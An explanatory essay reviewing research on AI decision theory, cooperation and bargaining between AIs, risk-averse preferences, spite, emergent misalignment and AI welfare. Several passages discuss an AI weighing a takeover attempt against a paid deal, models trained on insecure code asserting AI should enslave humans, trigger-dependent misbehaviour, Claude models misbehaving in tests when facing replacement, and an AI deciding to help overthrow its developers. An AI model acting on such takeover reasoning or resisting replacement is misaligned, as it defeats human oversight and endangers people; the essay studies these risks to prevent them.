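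As models' scores on the capability questions have risen, their attitudes have changed too. *Every major LLM is a 1-box smoking thirder* reports that, in the 2024 study, models that did better on the capability questions and on general tests were more likely to take one box in Newcomb's problem. Its own informal test, on models current in early 2026, found that every major LLM takes one box, chooses to smoke in the smoking problem, and answers one third in the Sleeping Beauty problem. In the smoking problem, a gene causes both a love of smoking and cancer, but smoking itself is harmless. Causal decision theory favours smoking, and a simple version of evidential decision theory favours abstaining. Taking one box and choosing to smoke is consistent with functional decision theory, but not with causal decision theory or that simple version of evidential decision theory.

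*Opus 4.7 Part 1*, a commentary on Anthropic's report about its model Claude Opus 4.7, describes a nearly perfect trend among the company's models: the better a model understands decision theory, the more often it gives the answer that evidential decision theory favours. Yet when asked, Opus 4.7 says it doesn't endorse that theory. Members of the team that made the dataset of questions replied that evidential and functional decision theory almost always agree on them, so the trend fits either theory about equally well. They tentatively plan to add questions on which some of these theories differ. The distinction matters less for ECL, because both theories favour cooperating with a near-copy.

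Nobody knows what causes the trend. Better reasoning may lead models away from causal decision theory, or newer models may have been trained on more text by people who reject it. In either case, Nguyen's preference for competence over particular views is harder to act on than it sounds if competence and views tend to change together.

Training can also change a model's view unintentionally. In *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas*, researchers trained Kimi K2.6, a Chinese language model, with reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a high score. The model played against copies of itself. Two cooperators earned 1 point each, and two defectors earned nothing. When a defector faced a cooperator, the defector earned 2 points and the cooperator lost 1. The researchers sampled 16 answers at a time and scored each one by its average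 result against the other 15. If half the answers in a group cooperate, each cooperator scores about −0.07 and each defector about 1.07. Training then reinforces defection, even though every copy would earn 1 point if all cooperated and nothing if all defected.

After this training, Kimi was 3.4 times as likely to call causal decision theory correct when asked directly. On DTBench's attitude questions, 24 answers moved from the evidential side to the causal side and 2 moved the other way. Nguyen had not expected much transfer between what models endorse and how they act, but here training on a game changed the model's answers to abstract philosophical questions. The researchers stress that they chose a very simple setting to make the effect easy to observe. Ordinary training with several agents would probably push less consistently towards causal decision theory, though there could be far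 more of it, and developers might easily reverse the change afterwards. The experiment still gives developers a reason to check a model's attitudes, even if they don't want to choose them.

There is less evidence on whether AIs would cooperate because they are alike. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* reports that signals of similarity can lead language models to cooperate. It measures similarity partly by how often two models give the same answers to Newcomb-like questions, on which two random guessers would agree about 34 per cent of the time. This suggests that models can treat likeness as a reason to cooperate, which ECL requires. But DiGiovanni's objection is about agents with different values, and models that answer philosophical questions alike may well have similar values too.

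### Preferences that are easy to satisfy

Cooperation also depends on what each side wants. Nguyen uses "fussiness" to mean, roughly, how hard an agent's preferences are to satisfy, a term she first came across in an unpublished report by Megan Kinniment from 2021 or 2022. She hopes that other intelligent life would find an unfussy AI from Earth easier to cooperate with and be less likely to end up in conflict with it. This matters for acausal reasons, but also to anyone who cares about those other beings, for instance because their values may be closer to ours than an uncontrolled AI's. The case for unfussy AI could therefore hold even if DiGiovanni is right about ECL. It is weaker if humans keep control, because the AI would then presumably act on human preferences.

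Nguyen gives several definitions, which rank the same preferences differently:

- An agent is fussier if fewer possible states of the world would broadly satisfy it.
- An agent is fussier if it is less satisfied in some default state, which someone would have to specify.
- An agent is fussier if it demands more when others try to make a deal with it.

An AI that wants the world to stay exactly as it is would be extremely fussy by the first definition, since almost any change would disappoint it, but not fussy at all by the second if the default is that nothing changes.

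Distant agents can hardly frustrate or please an AI that cares only about what happens to itself. This makes it compatible with them in one sense, but it also leaves them with nothing to offer it in a trade. Developers who want an AI to avoid conflict could therefore end up training for the opposite traits from developers who want it to make deals.

Nguyen lists four properties that researchers could study and perhaps later influence. The first is the agent's attitude to risk and to extra resources. An AI that gains less and less from each additional galaxy has less reason to fight for another. Economists usually model risk aversion and diminishing returns as the same thing, but she thinks it may be worth separating them. An AI could value every galaxy equally and still dislike gambling with them.

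The second property is how much the AI cares about distant places. If it cares only about what happens nearby, some conflicts are prevented but some trades are also ruled out, as with the AI that cares only about itself. Nick Bostrom's 2014 idea of "value porosity" offers a way to keep those trades. Bostrom, whose motivation was slightly different from Nguyen's, considered AIs that care about the whole universe but have preferences that others can satisfy extremely easily. For example, if an AI wanted a certain small object to exist in as many places as possible, a distant civilisation could please it using almost no resources.

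Several people Nguyen consulted think the third property, having something to lose, is very important, although nobody has defined it precisely. An agent that can keep what it values by cooperating has a reason to avoid war, while one that expects to get nothing either way may as well fight. Whether an AI has something to lose depends on its circumstances as well as its preferences, so people can affect this by how they treat the AI.

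The fourth is how strongly the AI maximises. Single-minded "consequentialist" agents, a concept of Daniel Kokotajlo's, seem fussier than agents with several ordinary, common-sense values. Nguyen recommends consulting Kokotajlo on this, and admits that the concept is still fuzzy and that dogmatic agents complicate it. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum wrote that ideological fanatics refuse to compromise, and may think they have little to lose because they believe God or history is on their side. Fanatics can therefore be very fussy without maximising anything.

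Nguyen suggests measuring AI models' attitudes to risk and testing whether prompts or further training can change those attitudes in ways that carry over to new situations. She calls such interventions extremely simple and unlikely to work, but expects little resistance to them because people generally like the idea of risk-averse AI, even if they would not make it a priority. Kokotajlo proposed theoretical work on which kinds of training produce preferences with diminishing returns.

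### Paying a risk-averse AI not to take over

In 2026, MacAskill proposed making AI risk-averse so that it would find a deal with humans more attractive than an attempt to seize power. Nguyen, by contrast, mostly has in mind an AI that has already escaped control and may meet other intelligent life.

Suppose an AI has a 50 per cent chance of taking over and gaining $1,000 trillion, and gets nothing if it fails. If it values money linearly, the attempt is worth $500 trillion to it, so people would have to offer it at least that much not to try. Suppose instead that it values an amount x at x/(x + $1 billion). The first $1 billion then gives it half the satisfaction it could ever get, and $1,000 trillion gives it nearly all of it. A 50 per cent chance of nearly full satisfaction is worth about as much to it as a certain $1 billion, so the minimum offer falls by a factor of about 500,000.

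Both prices assume that the AI is sure to receive the money, but MacAskill himself doubts whether people can make credible promises to an AI. The same arithmetic shows how much this matters.

| AI's confidence that humans will pay | Price for the linear AI | Price for the risk-averse AI |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $500 trillion | $1 billion |
| 80% | $625 trillion | about $1.7 billion |
| 60% | about $833 trillion | $5 billion |
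| 40% | $1,250 trillion | No sum is enough |

A small payment is enough to secure the risk-averse AI's cooperation as long as it is considerably more confident that people will pay than that it could take over. Once its confidence in being paid falls below its chance of a successful takeover, no offer can work, because even unlimited wealth would satisfy it only slightly more than taking over.

*The case for satiating cheaply satisfied AI preferences* argues that an AI's unintended preferences could plausibly include a desire for reward that developers could easily satisfy, and that refusing to do so would needlessly turn a cooperative AI into an adversary. It recommends that developers consider satisfying such preferences as long as they haven't caught the AI behaving dangerously, and only if doing so doesn't make the AI less useful or substantially risk making it more ambitious. An AI that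 had already received such benefits would have some evidence that people keep their promises, although a promise of $1 billion would be much harder to keep.

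## Preventing the worst outcomes: conflict, spite, reversed goals and mistreatment

The remaining items on Nguyen's list are mainly about avoiding terrible outcomes. These could be worse than an AI wasting the galaxy's resources on something pointless, because an AI that creates suffering on purpose could make the future worse than an empty one.

### Bargaining with less to lose

Two sides can fail to reach a deal that would have helped both. A haggling buyer and seller, for example, both misstate the price they would accept, so they may walk away from a sale that suited them. The same failure between powerful AIs could mean war. Nguyen thinks work on this is urgent because such failures often follow hasty commitments, which AIs or people might make before anyone in charge has thought about the problem. In *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, DiGiovanni imagines two AIs that each lock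 a successor into demanding 60 per cent of some resource before either can see what the other has done.

A safe Pareto improvement (SPI) is a change in how agents bargain that leaves none of them worse off than their default way of bargaining would, whatever that default is. For example, the agents might agree to simulate a war if talks fail and to honour the result. They don't have to agree on what is fair.

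Another kind of SPI uses a surrogate goal, which an agent adopts so that others will threaten that goal instead of what the agent really values. Suppose Alice threatens to spend $100 on adverts attacking Bob's business. Bob could make his AI care as much about stopping her from burning $100 as about stopping the adverts. Alice could then threaten to burn the money instead and be just as likely to get her way, but Bob would lose nothing if she carried out the threat.

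The gain depends on everything else staying the same. Suppose A and B usually reach a deal worth 4 to each, but bargaining breaks down 20 per cent of the time and each side loses 10 in the conflict that follows. If they redirect the conflict so that each side loses only 1, each gains 0.2 × 9 = 1.8 on average. But each side now has less to lose from a breakdown and may bargain harder.

| Situation | A expects | B expects |
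|---|---|---|
| Default | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Conflict costs 1 and nothing else changes | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| A also demands 3 more from each deal, and B gives way | 5.4 | 0.6 |
| Both demand more, and bargaining breaks down 60% of the time | 1.0 | 1.0 |

If A demands more, B ends up worse off than it would be without the arrangement, so B should refuse it. If both demand more, so many deals fail that neither benefits from the milder conflict.

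DiGiovanni therefore considers requiring an agent to make the same demands as it would if the other side had refused to take part. A stricter test requires it to make the same demands as it would if it had known about the refusal in advance. An AI that demands 60 per cent from everyone would pass the first test, but it would fail the second if it would have demanded only 50 per cent without the prospect of milder conflict. Nobody has settled whether the stricter test is necessary. If it is, developers may have to give an AI its surrogate goal before anyone decides what it will demand.

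Another way to keep demands the same is to improve every outcome in proportion. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) applies this to a version of Chicken, a game in which each player wants the other to swerve. The players first commit to what they will actually do, and what they will pay each other, for each possible pair of written answers. Each player then writes "dare" or "swerve" on paper.

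| What the players write | Payoffs in the original game | Payoffs under the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| First dares, second swerves | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| First swerves, second dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

Each new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5. Players therefore rank gambles the same way as before, and have exactly as much reason to write "dare" as they had to dare. The extra value comes from an option for the second player to concede, which is worth 8 to the first player and nothing to the second, who would never choose it without compensation. If the first player writes "dare" and the second writes "swerve", the second concedes and receives 3 in return. If both write "dare", they draw lots, with a five in twelve chance that both really dare and a seven in twelve chance that both swerve.

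Sauerberg and Oesterheld also generated 50,000 random two-player games at each of seven sizes, and found that allowing payments made SPIs of this kind much more common. But payments also tended to make it harder for players to agree on which SPI to use, which could recreate the bargaining problem SPIs are meant to solve.

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) offers a partial solution for agents that can read each other's code. In its example, two AI assistants arrange a meeting between their clients. One client values the first slot at 3 and the second at 1, the other values them the other way round, and both value a third slot at 1. If both assistants insist on their client's favourite, the meeting doesn't happen. But they could be programmed to check for such a clash and move to the third slot. The paper proves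 that, under certain assumptions, players will always be willing to renegotiate at least this far, to a result that gives each of them as much as the efficient deal they like least. One assumption is that nobody expects others to punish them for being willing to renegotiate, which may not hold between hostile powers.

In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) ran what they believe are the first experiments on surrogate goals. They wanted a language model to give in to threats to burn money exactly as often as to ordinary threats. They prepared 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat, an equally costly threat to burn money, and a pointless threat, such as spending the money on pineapple pizzas. In one scenario, a fraudulent company tells a restaurant owner to buy a listing in its directory or it will spread rumours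 about him.

Explaining the idea in a prompt worked poorly. Fine-tuning (further training on examples) worked much better, and so did a three-step method in which the model checks for a threat to burn money, rewrites it as an ordinary threat, and responds to the rewritten version without seeing the original. Keeping the steps apart matters because a model that knows the threat is harmless may be less willing to give in. The three-step method also had the fewest side effects. When money might burn for reasons unrelated to threats, the method changed the models' choices by about 1 to 5 percentage points, compared with about 9 for fine-tuning.

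These results partly answer Nguyen's question about whether surrogate goals make an AI worse at other tasks, since the better methods had little or no effect on standard tests. She also asked whether surrogate goals survive further training, which the experiments did not examine. The experiments used old models such as GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Opus, whose only options were to give in or refuse. No one tested whether a real opponent would believe in the surrogate goal, and an opponent who doesn't has no reason to redirect its threats.

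Nguyen expects safe Pareto improvements (SPIs) to be most valuable if humans keep control, because humans would then receive much of the benefit. But strict control can also prevent SPIs. DiGiovanni considers a rule that an AI must never change its values without human approval. If a war killed everyone who could give approval, the AI could never adopt a surrogate goal. He would add an exception for that case, but an AI might misapply or abuse any such exception.

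### Spite and AI personality

Nguyen borrows Finnveden's idea that training may push AIs towards a few broad personality types. If so, researchers could find out which types exist and select good ones, such as AIs that are kind or accept correction. Nguyen particularly wants to select against spite, which means valuing the frustration of others' preferences for its own sake. An indifferent AI might hurt people in its way, but a spiteful one would have a reason to seek out people to hurt. Selecting against spite might also make it harder to use a controlled AI for cruelty.

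Nguyen suspects that AIs could learn spite from human ideas about justice. Many people want wrongdoers to suffer even when the punishment deters nobody, and an AI that learns from them might take this much further. As a cherry-picked example, she reports that GPT-4 recommended 6.3 billion years of solitary confinement for a revived Hitler. She proposes giving language models a few examples of punishments that people consider just and testing whether the models generalise to extreme spite. Removing every inclination to punish could leave AIs unable to deter aggression, and Center on Long-Term Risk's *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* raises the question of how to avoid reinforcing vengefulness without going that far.

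A LessWrong commenter doubted that personality types exist. AIs could fall anywhere on each of many dimensions, and if they mostly imitate people, they should cover roughly the range of human variation.

David Althaus, who has studied malevolence in people, asked in a comment why Nguyen singled out spite. In humans, spite tends to occur with other "dark" traits, and he thought the same might be true of AIs. He also wanted to target ideological fanaticism, which he linked to poor reasoning and often to hatred of outsiders. DiGiovanni answered that researchers had studied spite more than other malevolent preferences, and added, less confidently, that it is easier to say what kind of training would produce spite. Althaus replied that developers could simply tell the people who rate an AI's answers to penalise malevolent or fanatical reasoning.

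Later evidence supports Althaus on clustering. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained models to write insecure code without telling the user. The models then gave malicious advice and asserted that AI should enslave humans, even in conversations unrelated to code. This did not happen when the users in the training data asked for insecure code for a computer security class. The models seem to have learned something about the kind of character who would secretly write bad code.

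Researchers have since found traces of such characters inside models. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) identifies a pattern of internal activity that is shared by four unrelated kinds of harmful training and exists before any of them. Blocking this pattern during training cut the rate of misaligned answers from 27.7 per cent to zero. Adding it to a model that had received no harmful training produced misaligned answers up to 45.4 per cent of the time.

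In *"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment*, Lulla, Collins and colleagues (2026) trained models to be narcissistic, psychopathic or Machiavellian (manipulative and cynical), using answers to personality questionnaires, some with as few as 36 items. Whichever trait they trained, the models scored highest on Machiavellianism. The models also told more lies and approved of more harmful acts, though the questionnaires contained no instructions to do either.

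The traits can be separated, however. Berg and Lulla (2026), in *Exploitation Without Deception*, amplified three dark features in one model, Llama 3.3. It became more exploitative and callous, and its score for enjoying others' suffering rose from 1.25 to 2.33 on a five-point scale, but it did not become more deceptive. One of their two tests of deception may be too crude to detect a change, since even a model told to play a Machiavellian character gave the same answers. If the result holds, a developer who checks an AI only for deception could miss its cruelty.

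Traits can be correlated without forming distinct types. The more of the harmful pattern researchers added, the larger its effect. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) finds that a model's usual helpful character lies along a continuous direction, and that the model can drift from that character during some ordinary conversations. Both findings fit the LessWrong commenter's picture of continuous variation better than a small set of types. But Nguyen's proposal doesn't need types. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Model Persona Research Agenda* loosely defines personas as collections of correlated tendencies, and those correlations are enough for training on one trait to affect others.

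Althaus's remedy looks harder to carry out than it did in 2024. According to work listed by the Center on Long-Term Risk, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 15.9 per cent of the time after training on unpopular tastes in music and architecture. A rater looking for malevolence would see nothing wrong with those training examples. Penalising bad reasoning may also teach a model to hide it. Inoculation prompting is a partial solution that adds an instruction asking for the unwanted trait to the training examples. The model can then fit the examples with less change to its general character, and it shows less of the trait once the instruction is removed, although similar instructions can still bring the trait back.

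Nguyen's own experiment would use examples in a prompt, without further training. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) cites a 2026 paper reporting that narrow examples in a prompt can make a model broadly misaligned. It is worth testing whether examples of justified punishment have the same effect, because ordinary training data contains so many of them.

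### Malevolent people

An AI without spite could still do great harm if a cruel person controlled it. Nguyen uses "malevolent" for people with sadistic, psychopathic, narcissistic or Machiavellian traits, and mostly defers to a 2020 report by Althaus and Tobias Baumann, *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*. They argue that malevolent people often rise to power, that such leaders have caused enormous harm, and that they could corrupt humanity's long-term future. Advanced AI adds to the danger because a ruler who has it may no longer need soldiers and officials, who can refuse to cooperate.

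Nguyen is more optimistic than the report about teaching particular groups to spot malevolent people. She suggests training civil servents who work on AI, though she would prefer to train employees of AI companies if there is a way to reach them. This could help even if advanced AI arrives soon. But *What is malevolence?* warns that malevolent people can be hard to recognise, partly because malevolence is a matter of degree and is compatible with moral convictions. Poor training could lead staff to suspect colleagues who are merely blunt or unpopular and to miss malevolent people who are charming. Rules that stop any one person from directing a powerful AI alone would help without requiring anyone to judge character.

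Psychologists who study the dark traits describe their common core as a tendency to pursue one's own interests while disregarding, accepting or provoking harm to others. Amareis took this to mean that the core is carelessness, and expected a capable AI with a careless goal to behave in a Machiavellian way whatever its personality. If so, removing spite would prevent deliberate cruelty but leave much of the manipulation.

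### Near misses and reversed goals

A near miss is an almost successful attempt to give an AI good goals that turns out worse than an outright failure. An AI whose only goal is to make paperclips would not aim to make anyone suffer, but one that understands human values very well and has one detail wrong might. In the extreme case, a sign flip, the AI pursues the opposite of the intended goal. Nguyen gives the example of accidentally telling an obedient AI never to do anything that humanity's idealised values would "approve of" instead of "disapprove of".

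*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) describes an accidental sign flip at OpenAI. A bug reversed the reward while researchers were training GPT-2, an early language model, on human ratings. The model still wrote fluently, but it learned to produce the sexually explicit text that raters had been told to score lowest. The researchers were asleep and noticed only after training had finished.

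Nguyen doubts that an AI with flipped goals would reach the public, because its behaviour would be so bad that developers would notice and correct it. The GPT-2 case mostly supports her, since the people responsible found the problem as soon as they looked. She worries more about mistakes that users make after release. A chief executive might rely on a superintelligent AI with a five-page prompt that his team has patched together over time, in which someone has typed "fewest" instead of "most". A government minister's AI might have a similar error, and both systems could spend years gathering money and influence before anyone realised what goals they were pursuing.

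An AI able to run a company would probably recognise such a typo, so the story requires an AI that understands its instructions well but still follows them too literally. As an easy safeguard, Nguyen suggests that AI companies have a language model check every such prompt for obvious mistakes.

Goals could also flip during personality training. When Lulla and colleagues trained models on the opposite answers to the same questionnaires, the models scored well below the originals on dark traits, at 1.89 against 2.73 on a five-point scale. A developer who wanted a kinder AI but accidentally reversed the answers would get a darker one. Ordinary tests should reveal so large a change, but they can miss behavior like that of the models Betley and colleagues trained, which behaved badly only when a particular trigger appeared. Nguyen's argument that developers would catch a flipped AI therefore holds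 only if the AI behaves the same way in testing as in use.

### Treating AIs well in training

Nguyen gives three reasons to treat AIs well while training them, though she calls the arguments highly speculative. The first is the AIs' own welfare, since treating them badly may be wrong if they can be harmed. She points to work by Robert Long and Ethan Perez on whether AIs are sentient, but her other two reasons don't depend on the answer.

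Her second reason is that bad treatment could turn a potential partner into an enemy. She imagines an AI with modest values that differ from ours. It might want a little computing power to run train simulations, or want humans to revive its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) once they have safe advanced AI. People would presumably gladly grant either wish in return for honesty. But an AI that expects its developers to react badly to a confession may decide its best option is to help overthrow them.

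In November 2025 Anthropic committed to preserving the weights of every model it releases publicly for at least as long as the company exists. It also promised to interview models before retiring them and to record their preferences about future models, without promising to act on those preferences. One reason it gave was that some Claude models had misbehaved in tests when they faced replacement.

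This gives an AI part of what Nguyen proposes in the example. Preserving the weights makes it possible to revive the AI later, but nobody has promised to do so, and the commitment lasts only as long as the company. The policy removes one reason to resist retirement, but it doesn't reward honesty, because the AI gets the benefit whether or not it admits to having misaligned goals. A reward for honesty would work only if the AI believed the promise, as with paying a risk-averse AI not to take over. Developers make their promises harder to believe when they deceive their models in tests.

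The third reason is acausal. Distant agents may care a lot about how we treat the AIs we train, and if our decisions are linked to theirs, treating AIs well could be part of a cooperative exchange. The doubts about evidential cooperation in large worlds apply here too, and we would also have to guess what those agents count as good treatment.
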